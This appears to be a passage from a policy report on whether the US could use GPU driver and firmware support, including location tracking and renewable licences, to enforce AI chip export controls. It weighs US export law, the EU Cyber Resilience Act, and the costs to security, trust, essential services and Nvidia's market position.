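US export rules cover software as well as chips. Under the Export Administration Regulations, letting someone in China download a controlled program from a US server counts as an export. But the strictest software rules for AI chips apply to programs used to develop or produce the chips. Drivers and toolkits for using a GPU generally fall into less restricted categories. Companies on the government's Entity List face tighter limits, since suppliers usually need a licence to send them anything the regulations cover, including ordinary software.

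The regulations also forbid people to service, sell, finance or use an item if they know it was exported illegally. This rule, called General Prohibition Ten, is the main legal reason Nvidia can't repair smuggled GPUs. It would probably also apply if an Nvidia engineer supplied a special update for one. A public download page differs because Nvidia doesn't know which GPU will receive the file.

Location tracking could therefore change Nvidia's legal position. If the software reported that a particular H100 had moved from Malaysia to China without permission, Nvidia would know that a violation had probably taken place. It might then have to stop supporting that GPU, even if Congress had not passed a law about software updates.

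Open-source software is much harder to restrict. The regulations generally do not apply to software published without limits on redistribution, apart from special conditions for some encryption code. This exemption covers most of PyTorch, vLLM and llama.cpp. Nvidia's driver is free to download, but its licence limits redistribution, so it may not qualify. Restrictions on published source code would also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, although national security can justify some regulation.

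For new exports, the US government could make a firmware licence a condition of sale. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, already has the authority to set such conditions. It is less clear whether the bureau could force the owner of an exported GPU to install new firmware years later. Petrie also leaves this open and offers the incentives as an alternative.

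### The European duty to supply security updates

The European Union is moving in the opposite direction, toward requiring support. Its Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers fix security flaws in digital products for as long as buyers can reasonably expect to use them, and for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Updates must normally be free. The maximum fine for breaking the main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

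These duties begin on 11 December 2027 and apply to products that manufacturers put on the EU market from then on. They therefore do not cover the V100s, A100s and H100s already in European data centres, unless someone substantially modifies the product. A duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting has applied since September 2026 and does cover older products.

If Nvidia sells a GPU in Europe in 2028, the Act would normally require it to provide security updates until at least 2033. Nvidia could not end them early or refuse them to an owner who had not registered. It could still withhold new features, because the Act requires manufacturers to separate them from security updates where technically possible.

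The Act does not specifically address licences that stop a GPU from working. Nvidia would have to secure such a mechanism against attack, as it would any other part of the product. A firmware licence for European customers would probably need agreement between the US and the EU, because otherwise one government could switch off computers in the other's territory.

### The costs of withholding support

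The most immediate drawback is weaker security. Attackers who broke into an unpatched cluster could use it for their own AI work, so withholding fixes could give computing power to more dangerous users. A government could avoid this by withholding only new features, but an owner who still receives fixes has less reason to register or accept a licence.

Buyers in poorer countries would face much the same difficulties as universities. Even targeted rules create work for lawful customers. New US rules require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The International Computer Concepts executive said that customers in Malaysia who had passed background checks now faced further compliance requirements.

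Early withdrawal would also turn working machines into waste, though the weight is small by global standards. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg. If owners scrapped four million Hopper GPUs in similar servers, the waste would weigh about 65,000 tonnes, or about 0.1% of the 62 million tonnes of electronic waste that the United Nations counted worldwide in 2022. Many owners would sell the servers instead. The greater loss would be the energy and money that went into making the chips.

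A renewable licence could make GPUs stop working suddenly. Nvidia's statement mentions GPUs in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, where even a short interruption could be dangerous. CNAS would limit its measures mainly to data-centre chips, which would remove much of this risk. But hospitals and other essential services also rent data-centre GPUs, so regulators would have to choose how long each licence lasts. If their licensing system failed for two weeks, GPUs with 6.4-day licences would stop, while those with newly issued 30-day licences would keep running. The longer licence would also give a smuggler up to 30 days of use.

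The threat of withdrawing software support can damage trust before anyone acts on it. In *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, Schneier (2025) quotes the Chinese regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips can report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this, but a law requiring such features would make future denials less convincing. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reports that China's government criticised the plan to add the three US chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026.

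Distrust of Nvidia would help its Chinese rivals, especially Huawei, which makes its own AI chips and software. Each developer who moves to Huawei's platform makes it more useful to other developers. In China, much of this shift would probably happen anyway. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there, so Chinese companies already have a strong reason to support local chips.

The effect could be larger in countries that can still choose between Nvidia and Chinese GPUs. A cloud company in Brazil or Indonesia might prefer Nvidia's faster GPUs today. But if it believed that the US government could stop them from working after a political dispute, it might accept slower Chinese ones, whose software the US government would not control.
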